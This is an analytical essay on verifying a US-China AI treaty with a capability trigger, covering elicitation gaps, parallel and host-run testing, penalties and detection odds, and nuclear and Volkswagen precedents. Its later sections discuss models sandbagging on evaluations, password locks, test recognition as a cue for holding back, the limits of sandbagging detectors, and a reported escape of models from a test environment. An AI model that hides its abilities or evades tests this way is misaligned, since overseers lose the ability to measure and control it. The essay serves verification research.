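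The testers could try to recover a harmless hidden skill, an exercise adapted from Greenblatt and colleagues' password experiments. The host could lock an ordinary skill, such as translation, behind a password in an open-weight model and give the testing state a copy. The testers would work on their own machines and return only the model's improved answers. The host could compare these with the answers the model gives when it receives the password, which would provide some evidence of the team's competence without revealing its methods. But locked skills sometimes come back after a single example, so success would be only modest evidence that the team could test a model whose abilities nobody knows.

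## What changes when one side is ahead?

A state can be ahead because it has the more capable model, or because its testers are better at bringing out what a model can do. The two leads often go together, since companies that build the best models also get the most practice at improving them. But a state that is short of chips has good reason to learn how to get more out of a weaker model, so treaty negotiators can't assume that the stronger model and the stronger testers will be on the same side.

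Suppose that one state, the leader, does have both, and that its rival is the laggard. The trigger is still a score of 60. If each state's testers tried both models within the agreed effort budget, they might get these invented results:

| | Leader's testers | Laggard's testers |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's model | 70 | 50 |
| Laggard's model | 62 | 45 |

Both models can score above 60, so both break the rule. If each state tests only its rival's model, the leader measures the laggard's model at 62 and finds a breach. The laggard measures the leader's model at 50 and finds none, so the state with the more dangerous model passes. If each state tests its own model and reports honestly, the leader reports 70 and the laggard reports 45, which reverses the verdicts.

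Most of the difference in this example comes from the testers' know-how. The leader's model scores only 5 or 8 points higher than the laggard's when the same testers run both, whereas the leader's testers get 17 or 20 points more than the laggard's from the same model. A government that saw only the self-reported scores of 70 and 45 would probably attribute the whole 25-point gap to the models.

Each side would also learn from the other's score. The laggard had thought its model could reach 45, and its engineers now know there are at least 17 more points to find, even if the leader never explains how. They might also suspect that their testers, having missed 17 points on their own model, probably missed about as many on the leader's, which would put that model at 67. That suspicion is reasonable but hardly enough to declare a breach. The leader knows its own model can reach 70, so it can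 tell from the laggard's score of 50 how far behind the laggard's testers are.

### Equal access, equal methods or equal results

Negotiators would probably start with equal access, because it is easy to write down. Each side might get 20 working days of fine-tuning through a service. In the example, the leader gets the better verdict but puts more of its secrets at risk, because the laggard's testers spend their time with the better model. The laggard may also keep the methods that added 17 points to its own model.

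Under equal methods, both teams would use the same prompts, scaffold and training data, and the outcome would depend on which side supplied them. With the laggard's methods, the leader's model scores 50 and the laggard's scores 45. Both models pass and neither side gives away valuable know-how, but the laggard still faces a rival that can raise its own model's score to 70. With the leader's methods, the scores are 70 and 62. Those verdicts are correct, but the leader has to share its know-how to get them.

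Equal results would mean that each government gets an equally good estimate of what the other's model can do. The laggard would need more time, more computing power or deeper access to make up for its weaker team, so the leader would have to give more than it gets. Equal results suit a capability trigger best, since the trigger is only as reliable as the worse of the two estimates.

### How far apart are the real models?

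Most published estimates of the gap in AI capability compare open-weight models with closed ones. This comparison is a rough guide to the gap between China and the United States, because most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese and the leading closed ones are American. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on its capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are about as far apart on the index, but OpenAI released them more than eight months apart, so a lag in months depends a good deal on how fast the leading models were improving at the time.

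Hacking ability is closer to what a treaty would limit. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed like closed models released 4 to 7 months before them. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2 did better on 70 short tasks than on a simulated company network, where an attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

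AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from these results. It also says the results don't predict whether later open-weight models will repeat the large jumps it saw in Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April. A newer estimate from October, listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on hacking.

Estimates of how far a single model lags can differ just as much. V4 Pro was about two months behind the leading American models by DeepSeek's own figures, five months behind on AISI's short tasks, and eight months behind according to CAISI (2026), as the US government's testing centre was then called.

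CAISI's method treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θ*ᵢ* and each task *j* a difficulty δ*ⱼ*, and the model's chance of success is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ*ᵢ* − δ*ⱼ*)).

CAISI chooses the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the scores, then looks for the date when American models reached the same ability as the model being tested. On its scale, a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so if V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 per cent of the time.

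Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it had the results, and two of its task sets were not public. *How far behind are open models* suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though it adds that poor hosting by outside companies may make open-weight models look worse on private tests. CAISI avoided that problem by running V4 Pro itself. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says CAISI probably has a political agenda and points out that an independent index shows a fairly steady gap, while CAISI's chart shows a widening one.

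All these estimates concern the lead in models. None compares American and Chinese testers on the same model, so the lead in know-how, which mattered most in the invented example, is unmeasured. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the Shanghai AI Lab's tests for extreme risks had produced results similar to his own company's. This is one hint that the gap in know-how may be small, but a remark about a few tests is too little evidence to base a treaty on.

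### Only one side has to ask

Either side can fine-tune the other's open-weight models without permission, but America's are much further behind the frontier than China's. On Epoch AI's index in May, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 151.6. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored 140.8, and its closed GPT-5.5 scored 158.2.

To test a closed model, Chinese testers need the developer's consent and, in practice, Washington's. Anthropic's chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos, according to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings commentary by MacCarthy and Schonander (2026). MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep Chinese access off the agenda of the current talks, and quote Paul Triolo's description of it as "politically radioactive". Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the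 Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that Chinese researchers say a meaningful safety assessment requires access to the system, a claim that people in Washington can easily take as pressure to share American technology.

If the laggard in the example publishes its weights, the leader can get its 62 without a treaty, but the laggard can't get even its 50. The laggard has already given away the access its negotiators would want to trade, and it can't take that access back. It could keep its next model closed, but then its companies would lose whatever they gained from publishing.

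### What American testers did with Chinese models

CAISI has published several evaluations of Chinese models. The first, of DeepSeek's models, followed an instruction in President Trump's AI Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI later evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking and, jointly with Britain's AISI, the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3 (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes the method most fully.

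| Published | Chinese model | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | On software and hacking tasks, the best American model solved over 20% more than DeepSeek's best |
| 12 December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | 40% on a set of hacking tasks (GPT-5: 73.5%), but slightly ahead of GPT-5 on one mathematics test |
| 1 May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About eight months behind overall |
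| 8 July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking ability similar to Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier |
| 23 July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 32% on a test of writing exploits, against 76% for the leading American models |

To test GLM-5.2, CAISI downloaded the weights from the model-sharing site Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers, so it needed neither Z.ai's service nor its agreement. It checked its set-up by reproducing Z.ai's published scores on two benchmarks. For most agent tasks, it used a standard scaffold and a fixed token budget. For mathematics, it used a prompt from Z.ai that mainly fixes the format of the answer. Scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without that prompt, which suggests that a rival's testers could easily underestimate a closed model if its developer tells them nothing.

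CAISI had the weights but did not run a worst-case test. It left the models' trained refusals in place and reports no fine-tuning in its account of the set-up. AISI says it probably underestimated GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro slightly because it made no special effort to elicit their capabilities. Refusals can't have been the main obstacle in CAISI's exploit tests, because GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten tasks that CAISI checked for refusals, but further training might still have raised the score.

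The Kimi K3 assessment, published a few days before Moonshot was due to release the weights, was narrower still, because the way the model was hosted meant the institutes could run only some of their hacking tests. Kimi K3 never achieved a full takeover of the target program in 41 tasks, while the leading American models averaged 20. On the simulated company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the American models, but it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. That single success may be the most important result for a treaty, because if the true success rate is 10 per cent and the attempts are independent, 22 attempts give a 90 per cent chance of at least one success.

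The institutes switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, such as separate filters, to measure the most those models could do. But outsiders can't easily check the comparison because the American models are unnamed, as Shen (2026) points out in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers one explanation for Kimi K3's weaker performance. If Moonshot trained Kimi K3 by distillation from Claude, as American officials allege, the training data would have contained little advanced hacking, because Anthropic's filters block it. This is only a guess, but it is a reason not to infer a model's dangerous capabilities from its general scores.

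The Chinese government appears not to have answered the test results directly. On 27 July, four days after the Kimi K3 assessment, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) accused Washington of stigmatising Chinese companies, but it was replying to a question about distillation. The foreign ministry's September statement, reported in The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, was also about distillation. The closest Chinese counterclaims are those that companies publish about their own models. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI measured it well below the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test.

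Beijing has some reason to distrust the tests. When the first DeepSeek evaluation appeared, the US Commerce Secretary called it a study of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it was clear that "American AI dominates", according to NIST. Asia Society considers CAISI indispensable to serious talks on testing but, for this reason, a politically awkward counterpart. It also notes that officials reportedly told CAISI in June to pause its evaluation reports. CAISI then published two in July, both on Chinese models.

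### Parallel testing

Under the most popular proposal for the current talks, each government would test only its own country's models. It would do so for its own reasons, not because the other had agreed to test, and would ask for no concession in return. The two governments would exchange testing protocols, red-teaming methods and ways to reduce risks. MacCarthy and Schonander credit Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, with the word "parallel" for this approach.

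Singer, also of Carnegie, wants the two sides to discuss how to organise a red team, the group that tries to make a model misbehave. He opposes sharing specialist knowledge in fields such as biology, or the prompts used to extract sensitive data. Some Chinese experts want something similar. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports that Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University suggests technical exchanges on evaluation and "joint or parallel" exercises. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wants the two countries to exchange evaluation methods, but says China would not accept being drawn into frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US".

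In the invented example, parallel testing starts from the self-reported 70 and 45. Better practice would mainly help the laggard, whose testers might get from 45 to 50 or 55 and become more careful about what they release. Getting to 62 would probably take the methods that Singer wants to withhold. Parallel testing also gives neither side a way to catch a false report, so a leader with a model at 70 could report 55.

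MacCarthy and Schonander would not count this as a failure, because they don't want the talks to aim at a binding treaty. They think red lines might come later, after the two sides have rebuilt some trust. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official whom they quote, would seek agreements that put some constraints on China's AI development and "modest constraints" on American capabilities. Those agreements would need the checking that parallel testing leaves out.

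Even a simple exchange needs a suitable organisation on each side. Asia Society finds no Chinese equivalent of CAISI. The China AI Safety and Development Association is a network that doesn't test models itself. Several of its members do, but the United States has put one of them on its trade blacklist.

### Handicaps and pooled methods

A treaty could instead correct for the weaker team's lower results. Both teams would first test the same open-weight model. If the leader's testers reached a score of 55 and the laggard's reached 38, the treaty would add the difference of 17 to the laggard's score for the leader's model. A score of 50 would become 67, and the laggard could declare a breach.

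Both sides would have a motive to do badly on the shared model. A leader that deliberately scored 45 there would cut the correction to 7 points and its own model's corrected score to 57, just inside the limit. A laggard that held back would inflate the correction and might push a harmless model over the limit. Even if both sides tested honestly, the correction could be wrong, because a team's shortfall may vary from one model to the next, as it did in the example, where it was 17 points on one model and 20 on the other.

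The two sides could also pool their methods and use the combined set on both models, which should produce scores of at least 70 and 62. The laggard would gain much more from the pool than it put in, unless its testers had found something the leader's had missed. A narrower version would require the host to share only its best prompts, settings and scaffold for its own model. CAISI did something similar when it used Z.ai's mathematics prompt. This could recover some of the 20 points the laggard's testers missed without teaching them to improve models in general. But the host would choose what to supply, and it could leave out whatever worked best.

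### Testers from a third country

If a single outside team tested both models, the difference in skill between the rivals' testers would not matter. Britain's AISI already tests Chinese and American models, and it ran the Kimi K3 tests jointly with CAISI. But Beijing would have little reason to treat AISI as neutral, because Britain is a US ally and AISI had to lobby Washington this autumn to keep its early access to American models.

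A more neutral country might have weaker testers. If they were only as good as the trailing side's, they would measure 50 and 45 and clear both models. They would also hold secrets from both sides, making them an obvious target for spies. MacCarthy and Schonander note that the International Network of AI Safety Institutes left China out when it began in 2024, so existing groups offer no easy starting point. Cai has argued that AI governance should not be a closed club of a few technological powers, so Chinese experts might welcome testers from elsewhere, provided the United States did not choose them.

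### Why would the leader agree?

On a narrow view, the leading state has little reason to agree to a fair test. It can already learn most of what the test would show about its rival by testing the rival's published models. It also has the more valuable model to lose, and an accurate test would lead to a ban on the model that keeps it ahead.

One reason for the leader to agree is that its lead is short. Estimates of how far recent Chinese models trail American ones range from about two to eight months, while Asia Society expects the two governments to need at least one to two years to build a working system for cooperation. By then the laggard will probably have a model as capable as the leader's is today, and the leader will want rules that it could have negotiated earlier from a stronger position. The leader could also lose its free access to Chinese weights, because Chinese developers can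 stop publishing them whenever they choose. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, even McGuire, who wants tighter export controls to keep the American lead as large as possible, sees no conflict between those controls and cooperation on safety.

The laggard's mistakes can also harm the leader. A government that thinks its model can reach only 45 may let the developer publish the weights, and then anyone with better methods can get the 62, including criminals in the leader's own country. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before the fixes had reached users, for roughly $1,000 each.

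## Can the host state run the test while the rival watches?

Each government could test its own model on its own machines with the rival's specialists in the room, which would make a false report harder to get away with. The host state would keep its weights, and the rival could keep its best elicitation methods secret. But everyone running the test would work for a government that wants a low score.

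*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, considers two simple arrangements. Governments could start exchanging self-reported results within a year, but these would give very little confidence on their own. Inspectors watching the developer's researchers at work would add some confidence, though it may be hard to give the inspectors enough access without creating security risks.

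### Five steps

| Step | What observers can check | What they take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the model | Whether the host has declared it, and whether a newer one is on sale | That the host has no stronger model in secret |
| Showing that it is the one in use | Whether it answers like the public version | That the army and the spies use the same model |
| Running the test | The tasks, attempts, working hours and computing time | That the staff use the best methods they know |
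| Observing | What appears on the screens and in the logs | That the screens and logs show everything |
| Reporting | Whether the marks follow from the logs | That the host has not left out better runs |

At the first step, the observers should pick the model from a declared list, because the host would probably offer a weak one. They also need to specify the exact version because, as Scher and Thiergart point out, developers often change a model between outside testing and release.

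The strict way to show that two copies are the same is to compare digital fingerprints of the weights, which requires hardware that both sides trust. For a rougher check that needs only ordinary access, the observers could put the same harmless questions to the test model and the public service and compare the answers. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, tried this kind of check on 16 online models, with 500 questions for each. Because a model can answer the same question differently each time, they first measured how often each model's answers varied. The method doesn't work for a model that has no public version.

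During the test, the observers can count attempts and tokens, which would expose a team that stopped at 1 million tokens on tasks that need 10 million. To judge whether the team had spent its effort well, they would have to study the prompts, the scaffold and the training examples, which would reveal the host's methods. A host-run test therefore protects the testing state's know-how but puts the host's at risk. If the leading state is the host, observers from the trailing state would see how to get a score of 70 from a model. Even an honest host has good reason to hide what the observers most need to see, so a dishonest host can plausibly cite secrecy when it refuses to show them its methods.

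Complete logs would let the observers re-mark the answers themselves. Scher and Thiergart also suggest that a verifier could repeat some tests and compare the results. Repetition would catch invented scores, but it would not expose a weak test, which would produce the same low score again.

### When does holding back pay?

A host can hold back by offering a weaker model, making a half-hearted effort, arranging for the model to underperform, or leaving results out of the report. A model might also hold back on its own, without its owner's knowledge. Penalties can deter only the host, but they give it a reason to check whether its model is holding back.

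Let *G* be what the host gains if it hides a high score, *L* the penalty if the other side catches it, and *p* the chance of being caught. Holding back pays when

*G*(1 − *p*) > *Lp*,

which is the same as *p* < *G* / (*G* + *L*).

In the invented treaty case, suppose that a confirmed 70 would force the host to withdraw a model worth $10 billion, and that being caught cheating would cost it $40 billion in sanctions and lost trade. Holding back is then profitable on average if the chance of being caught is below 20 per cent (10/50). At 10 per cent, the expected gain is $9 billion and the expected penalty is $4 billion. At 30 per cent, the expected gain falls to $7 billion and the expected penalty rises to $12 billion, so the host does better to test honestly.

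Doubling the penalty to $80 billion would lower the threshold to about 11 per cent. But the threat works only if the host believes its rival would carry it out, and a government may hesitate to impose $80 billion of sanctions over a suspiciously low score.

### Can outsiders tell?

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, by Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) of AISI, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic, is the most thorough published test of whether evaluators can detect models that hide their ability. A red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two had password locks, as in Greenblatt and colleagues' experiments, and hid their ability on some tests. The other three did not hide their ability. A blue team of similar size then had to identify which models were hiding theirs.

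The blue team had the models' weights, which is far more access than observers at a host-run test would get. In the first phase, it had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal signals, but it could not train the models. In the second, it had another 80 person-hours and could train them on up to 16 correct examples of a task. The table gives the probability the team assigned to each model being a sandbagger.

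| Model | What it really was | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagger on hacking tasks only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

The team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Its stated probabilities of sandbagging are probably more extreme than its real beliefs, because to win it had to give sandbaggers at least 90 per cent and harmless models no more than 50 per cent. Even so, it raised false alarms on all three harmless models at first, and reported that Cedar was the only model it would be happy to see released.

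Yew was a copy of a small model that the blue team already knew to be harmless, with added layers that did nothing. The team expected better performance from a model of that apparent size and took the poor results as a sign of deceit. An honest host government that had spent heavily on a disappointing model could face the same suspicion.

Access to the models' internals helped a little. The team used probes, which are simple detectors for signs of dishonesty in a model's activations. The probes correctly flagged Cedar, but they also flagged harmless habits, such as Baobab's frequent double negatives, and the team didn't trust them enough to act on them.

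Training access helped much more. Training on a single correct example raised Cedar's scores sharply, revealing that it had been hiding its ability. The team ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking tasks. Later analysis found that it would have raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points. But the same training also raised Baobab's score on a science test by 10 points, so an improvement doesn't prove that a model was hiding anything. Oak improved by only 13 points when it received the password, so most of its gain from training wasn't hidden skill either.

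Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it. Removal is also more useful for a capability trigger, because the treaty depends on what the model can do, not on whether somebody cheated. The observers could ask the host's staff to train a copy of the model on one correct example of each task and run the test again. This would take little time and reveal few secrets, but somebody would have to supply the examples.

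In an easier practice round of the game, where the red team made only a token effort, the blue team caught one of two sandbaggers and raised no false alarms. A state hiding a valuable model would presumably try harder. Models with a password lock may also be easier to unlock than models that hold back for reasons of their own. Taylor and colleagues say they can't estimate how often such methods succeed, because the two rounds involved only ten models and one blue team.

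### What the 2026 studies add

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, two of whom work at AISI, tried a statistical approach that needs only a model's answers. They collected 192 models' answers to eight sets of safety questions, which mostly measure how readily a model refuses harmful requests. Then they fitted a formula like the one CAISI used for DeepSeek V4 Pro, counting the safe answer as correct and adding a term for how sharply each question separates able models from less able ones. A model that fails easy questions and passes hard ones has an improbable pattern of answers, even if its total score looks normal. Examiners use the same idea to look for cheating by people.

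To test the method, the researchers told models in the prompt that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. They set the alarm to wrongly flag 10 per cent of ordinary models. It caught at least 80 per cent of cases in which a model changed its behaviour on only some questions. To catch a model that had shifted on every question, an auditor would also need an earlier estimate of its ability.

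An 80 per cent detection rate sounds like plenty for deterrence, but false alarms weaken it. Suppose that one host in ten holds back. In 100 tests, the alarm would then correctly flag 8 dishonest hosts and wrongly flag 9 honest ones. If false alarms lead to penalties with probability *f*, an honest host also expects to lose *Lf*, and holding back pays when

*G*(1 − *p*) > *L*(*p* − *f*).

With the earlier figures and *p* at 30 per cent, a false alarm rate of 10 per cent leaves $7 billion on the left side and $8 billion on the right, so honesty is only slightly better for the host. If the false alarm rate rises to 20 per cent, the right side falls to $4 billion and holding back becomes the better choice again. If honest and dishonest hosts are equally likely to be punished, the penalty deters nobody. In the first phase of the auditing game, the blue team accused one of the two sandbaggers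 and all three harmless models, so a penalty based on its accusations would have fallen more often on honest hosts than on dishonest ones.

*Below-Chance Blindness (2026)* borrows a test that psychologists use on people suspected of faking an impairment. Somebody who guesses on 100 questions with four options each should get about 25 right. A score of 10 would happen by luck less than once in 1,000 attempts, so someone who scores that low very probably knows the answers and is avoiding them. When told to underperform, the small models in the study favoured certain positions in the list of options instead of avoiding the correct answer. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) looks for that pattern, but warns that a sophisticated model could also imitate a normal spread of answers.

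Work on internal signals has had better results, under easier conditions. Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, made three small open models underperform on school science questions. They then changed one component of the signal inside the model, at a single layer, to the value it has when the model answers honestly. They measured recovery as

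*R* = (score after the change − locked score) / (honest score − locked score),

so that *R* = 1 means the model regained everything. The change restored the hidden ability in 28 of 33 runs, with a median recovery of 96 per cent. It failed at every layer against a fourth kind of lock, which alters many layers at once. A different method, which replays the internal traces of a password, did work on that lock.

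Tan and colleagues found the honest value by putting 40 questions to each model in both its honest and its locked state. Observers at a treaty test would have no sample they knew to be honest. They would also need access to the model's internals, which a host might well refuse.

### Asking the host to find planted skills

The observers could at least check the host team's competence by reversing the hidden-skill exercise that a testing state might use to prove its own. The testing state, or a third country, would hide 20 harmless skills in an open-weight model, and the host's team would try to recover them. Only the state that hid the skills would know how well the model could really perform.

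If the team recovers 17 of the 20, its success rate is 85 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 62 to 97 per cent, so the team could be mediocre or excellent. Testing 100 skills would take five times the work, and recovering 85 of them would narrow the interval to about 76 to 91 per cent. Even if the team recovered all 20, the lower limit would be 83 per cent. The planted skills must also be harder to unlock than those in the auditing game.

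A good result shows that the team is skilled, but not that it will use that skill on the real model. It has strong reasons to do well on the planted model and badly on its own country's. The check is still useful, because a host that has recovered 17 of 20 hidden skills can't later blame a missed 70 on inexperience. Observers can also compare the effort spent on each model. If the team needed three weeks and 40 training runs for the planted model, they can ask why it stopped after four days on the real one.

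A host might fail the check on purpose so that it can still claim inexperience. The treaty could discourage this by disqualifying tests from any team that recovered fewer than, say, 16 of the 20. Scher and Thiergart list proof of sufficient elicitation as something a verification system would need, but say it may be impossible for sufficiently advanced AI.

### Two nuclear precedents

Rivals have watched each other's weapons tests before. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited American and Soviet underground nuclear explosions to 150 kilotons, but a dispute over how to measure them delayed its ratification. In 1987, specialists from both countries' weapons laboratories met in Geneva to help the diplomats. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, the two sides decided to settle the dispute with an experiment in which both teams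 would measure two explosions, one in Nevada and one at Semipalatinsk in Soviet Kazakhstan.

The Americans wanted to use CORRTEX, a method that measures the size of an explosion by how fast its shock wave crushes a cable buried near the bomb. They took their own instruments, and photographs in the same centre's *JVE at Nevada Test Site* show the US Air Force loading 130,000 pounds of CORRTEX equipment for the flight to Semipalatinsk. The explosions took place on 17 August and 14 September 1988, and scientists from each country attended the other's test to measure the yield and discuss the results, according to the Reagan Library (1988). After the second test, the White House, which was not neutral because it was promoting CORRTEX, declared that the experiments had shown the method to be effective and unintrusive, in a statement also held by the Reagan Library.

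Seismic measurements from distant instruments provided a separate check, putting the Soviet explosion at 113 kilotons (Sykes and Ekstrom, 1989, *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*).

The experiment is a good model for agreeing on a method before relying on it. American and Chinese teams could both test the same open-weight model, at one site in each country, and find out why their scores differed. But the experiment is a poor model for catching a host that holds back, because an AI test result depends on the team's effort as well as the model. CORRTEX measures whatever explosion takes place, and the bomb's owners can't make a large one look small by trying less hard. AI also has no equivalent of the seismometer, which let scientists estimate the size of the explosion without its owners' help.

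START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, is a closer parallel to a host-run test. Each side launched its own missiles and then gave the other almost all the telemetry, the measurements that a missile's sensors transmit in flight. Each side also had to supply any playback equipment and formatting details the other needed to read the data (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*).

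An AI treaty could require the host to hand over the full record of a test, as was done with missile telemetry. The record would include every prompt, reply, failed run and training setting, along with software for reading it. But a host could spoil an AI test to mislead its rival, then run it again properly that night after the observers leave. Countries had more reason not to spoil a missile test, because doing so would waste an expensive missile and lose data that their own engineers wanted.

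### Evidence from outside the test

Observers who can't trust the test may find out more from people and events outside it. The work by Scher and colleagues is a draft treaty from MIRI, which wants to stop the development of superintelligence until somebody can make it safe. It limits computing power and research instead of tested capability, partly because the field has no reliable way to predict when a model will become dangerous. New training runs above 10²⁴ operations would be illegal. Its means of catching cheats could serve a capability trigger as well:

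- **Intelligence.** Each government would use its own satellites and intercepted signals, and would promise not to interfere with the other's or deliberately conceal violations from them.
- **Whistleblowers.** Governments would protect anyone who reported a violation in good faith, cancel any contract that forbade it, and offer asylum to the person's family too.
- **Interviews and auditors.** American and Chinese officials could question researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations.
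- **Challenge inspections.** A government would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year.

These tools suit a treaty on computing power better than one on test scores. A hidden data centre contains thousands of expensive chips and uses a lot of electricity, but a decision to hold back in a test may leave no trace except in a few people's memories.

The number of people who know therefore matters a great deal. Suppose that observers at the test have a 10 per cent chance of noticing that the host held back, and that each person who knows has an independent 0.5 per cent chance of reporting it. The total chance of being caught is about 12 per cent if five people know and about 21 per cent if 25 do. The second figure is just above the 20 per cent at which the host no longer gains by holding back in the earlier example. Interviewing the whole testing team somewhere its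 members felt safe might raise the chance further.

Whistleblowing has precedents, though a government may see it as treason. A 1992 US law offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union with knowledge of nuclear, chemical, biological or other advanced weapons. Scher and colleagues also considered paying whistleblowers, but warned that this could look like paying citizens to betray their country.

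A model's behaviour in the world can also contradict its official score. Scher and Thiergart expect that outsiders could often notice a powerful model from its effects on an economy or an army. They name AI development and cyber operations as important uses that would be hard to detect, and the invented treaty covers a cyber capability, breaking into networks. Accidents sometimes reveal that capability anyway. Tan and colleagues recount how OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and got into part of Hugging Face's systems. A rival that learned of a similar break-in would have good reason to question a reported score of 40, if it could establish whose model was responsible.

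The rival could then ask for a challenge inspection, but under MIRI's draft, every member of the treaty's executive council would have to agree. The council's first members would be the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of itself. The inspected state would also have to approve the inspectors. The rival would at least learn something from a veto, and might consider it reason enough to leave the treaty. If the inspection went ahead, the inspectors could look for unreported test runs and question the staff, but they could not measure the model themselves without the access that the host had refused.

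## Should the test be fixed in advance or adapt to the model?

Two governments can use a frozen protocol, agreeing on every detail of the test before it runs, including the prompts, scaffold, number of attempts and marking rules. The alternative is adaptive red-teaming, in which testers change their methods as they see how the model responds.

A protocol fixed in advance holds both sides to the same rules, which neither can change after seeing a result. The host can read every task beforehand and object to any that would expose a secret, and the testers reveal only the methods they agreed to write down. But the team that raised the invented model's score from 40 to 70 probably could not have done so with a script written a year earlier. Its members would have read the failed runs, noticed, for instance, that the model gave up too soon, and written new training examples to correct that. A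 government preparing an attack would do the same, so adaptive testing comes closer to the worst case.

### How Volkswagen passed its emissions tests

On 18 September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused Volkswagen of cheating on emissions tests. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* explains that software in certain diesel cars detected when a car was being tested and turned on the full emissions controls only then. In normal driving, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful gases, at up to 40 times the permitted level.

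The regulators found out because others had measured the cars under different conditions. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that in 2014, researchers at West Virginia University worked with the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT) to analyse emissions from cars in use. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW averaged at or below it, according to Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. Without the BMW, Volkswagen could have argued that real roads were a harder test than the law required. The inconsistency between the cars was a major reason the ICCT contacted the regulators. When the regulators demanded an explanation, Volkswagen admitted that its cars had a second set of engine settings, meant only for certification tests.

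A week after its accusation, the EPA (2015) told carmakers that it was adding checks for such software to its existing tests. An AI treaty could also let testers add checks, but cheating would be harder to discover in the first place. The researchers could drive a car that anyone could buy, whereas a rival can't try out a closed, unreleased model outside the official test.

### Leaked tasks and models that recognise tests

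Test questions often leak into the training data of later models, which testers call contamination. Evaluators can plant canary strings, unusual text that helps show whether a model has seen a published test, but keeping anything public out of training data is hard. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry ministry (ISED), the Canadian AI Safety Institute recommends holding back part of each test and comparing a model's scores on the two parts. Testers still disagree about how much to hold back. Holding back only a small share would do little good, because a developer can use the published questions to generate many similar ones.

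Private tests can make a model look less capable than its developer's claims do, as CAISI's software test did for GLM-5.2, though contamination is only one possible reason. Max Fenkell of Scale AI, who was promoting his company's own private test, told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning they learn the test instead of the skill.

Contamination normally raises a score, which suits a company that wants to sell its model. A host that wants to stay below a treaty's trigger would instead train its model to fail any leaked tasks.

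Keeping the tasks secret doesn't stop a model from noticing that it is taking a test. A model that always held back would be of little use to its owner, so it needs a cue for when to hold back. The test itself can be that cue, as it was for Volkswagen's emissions software.

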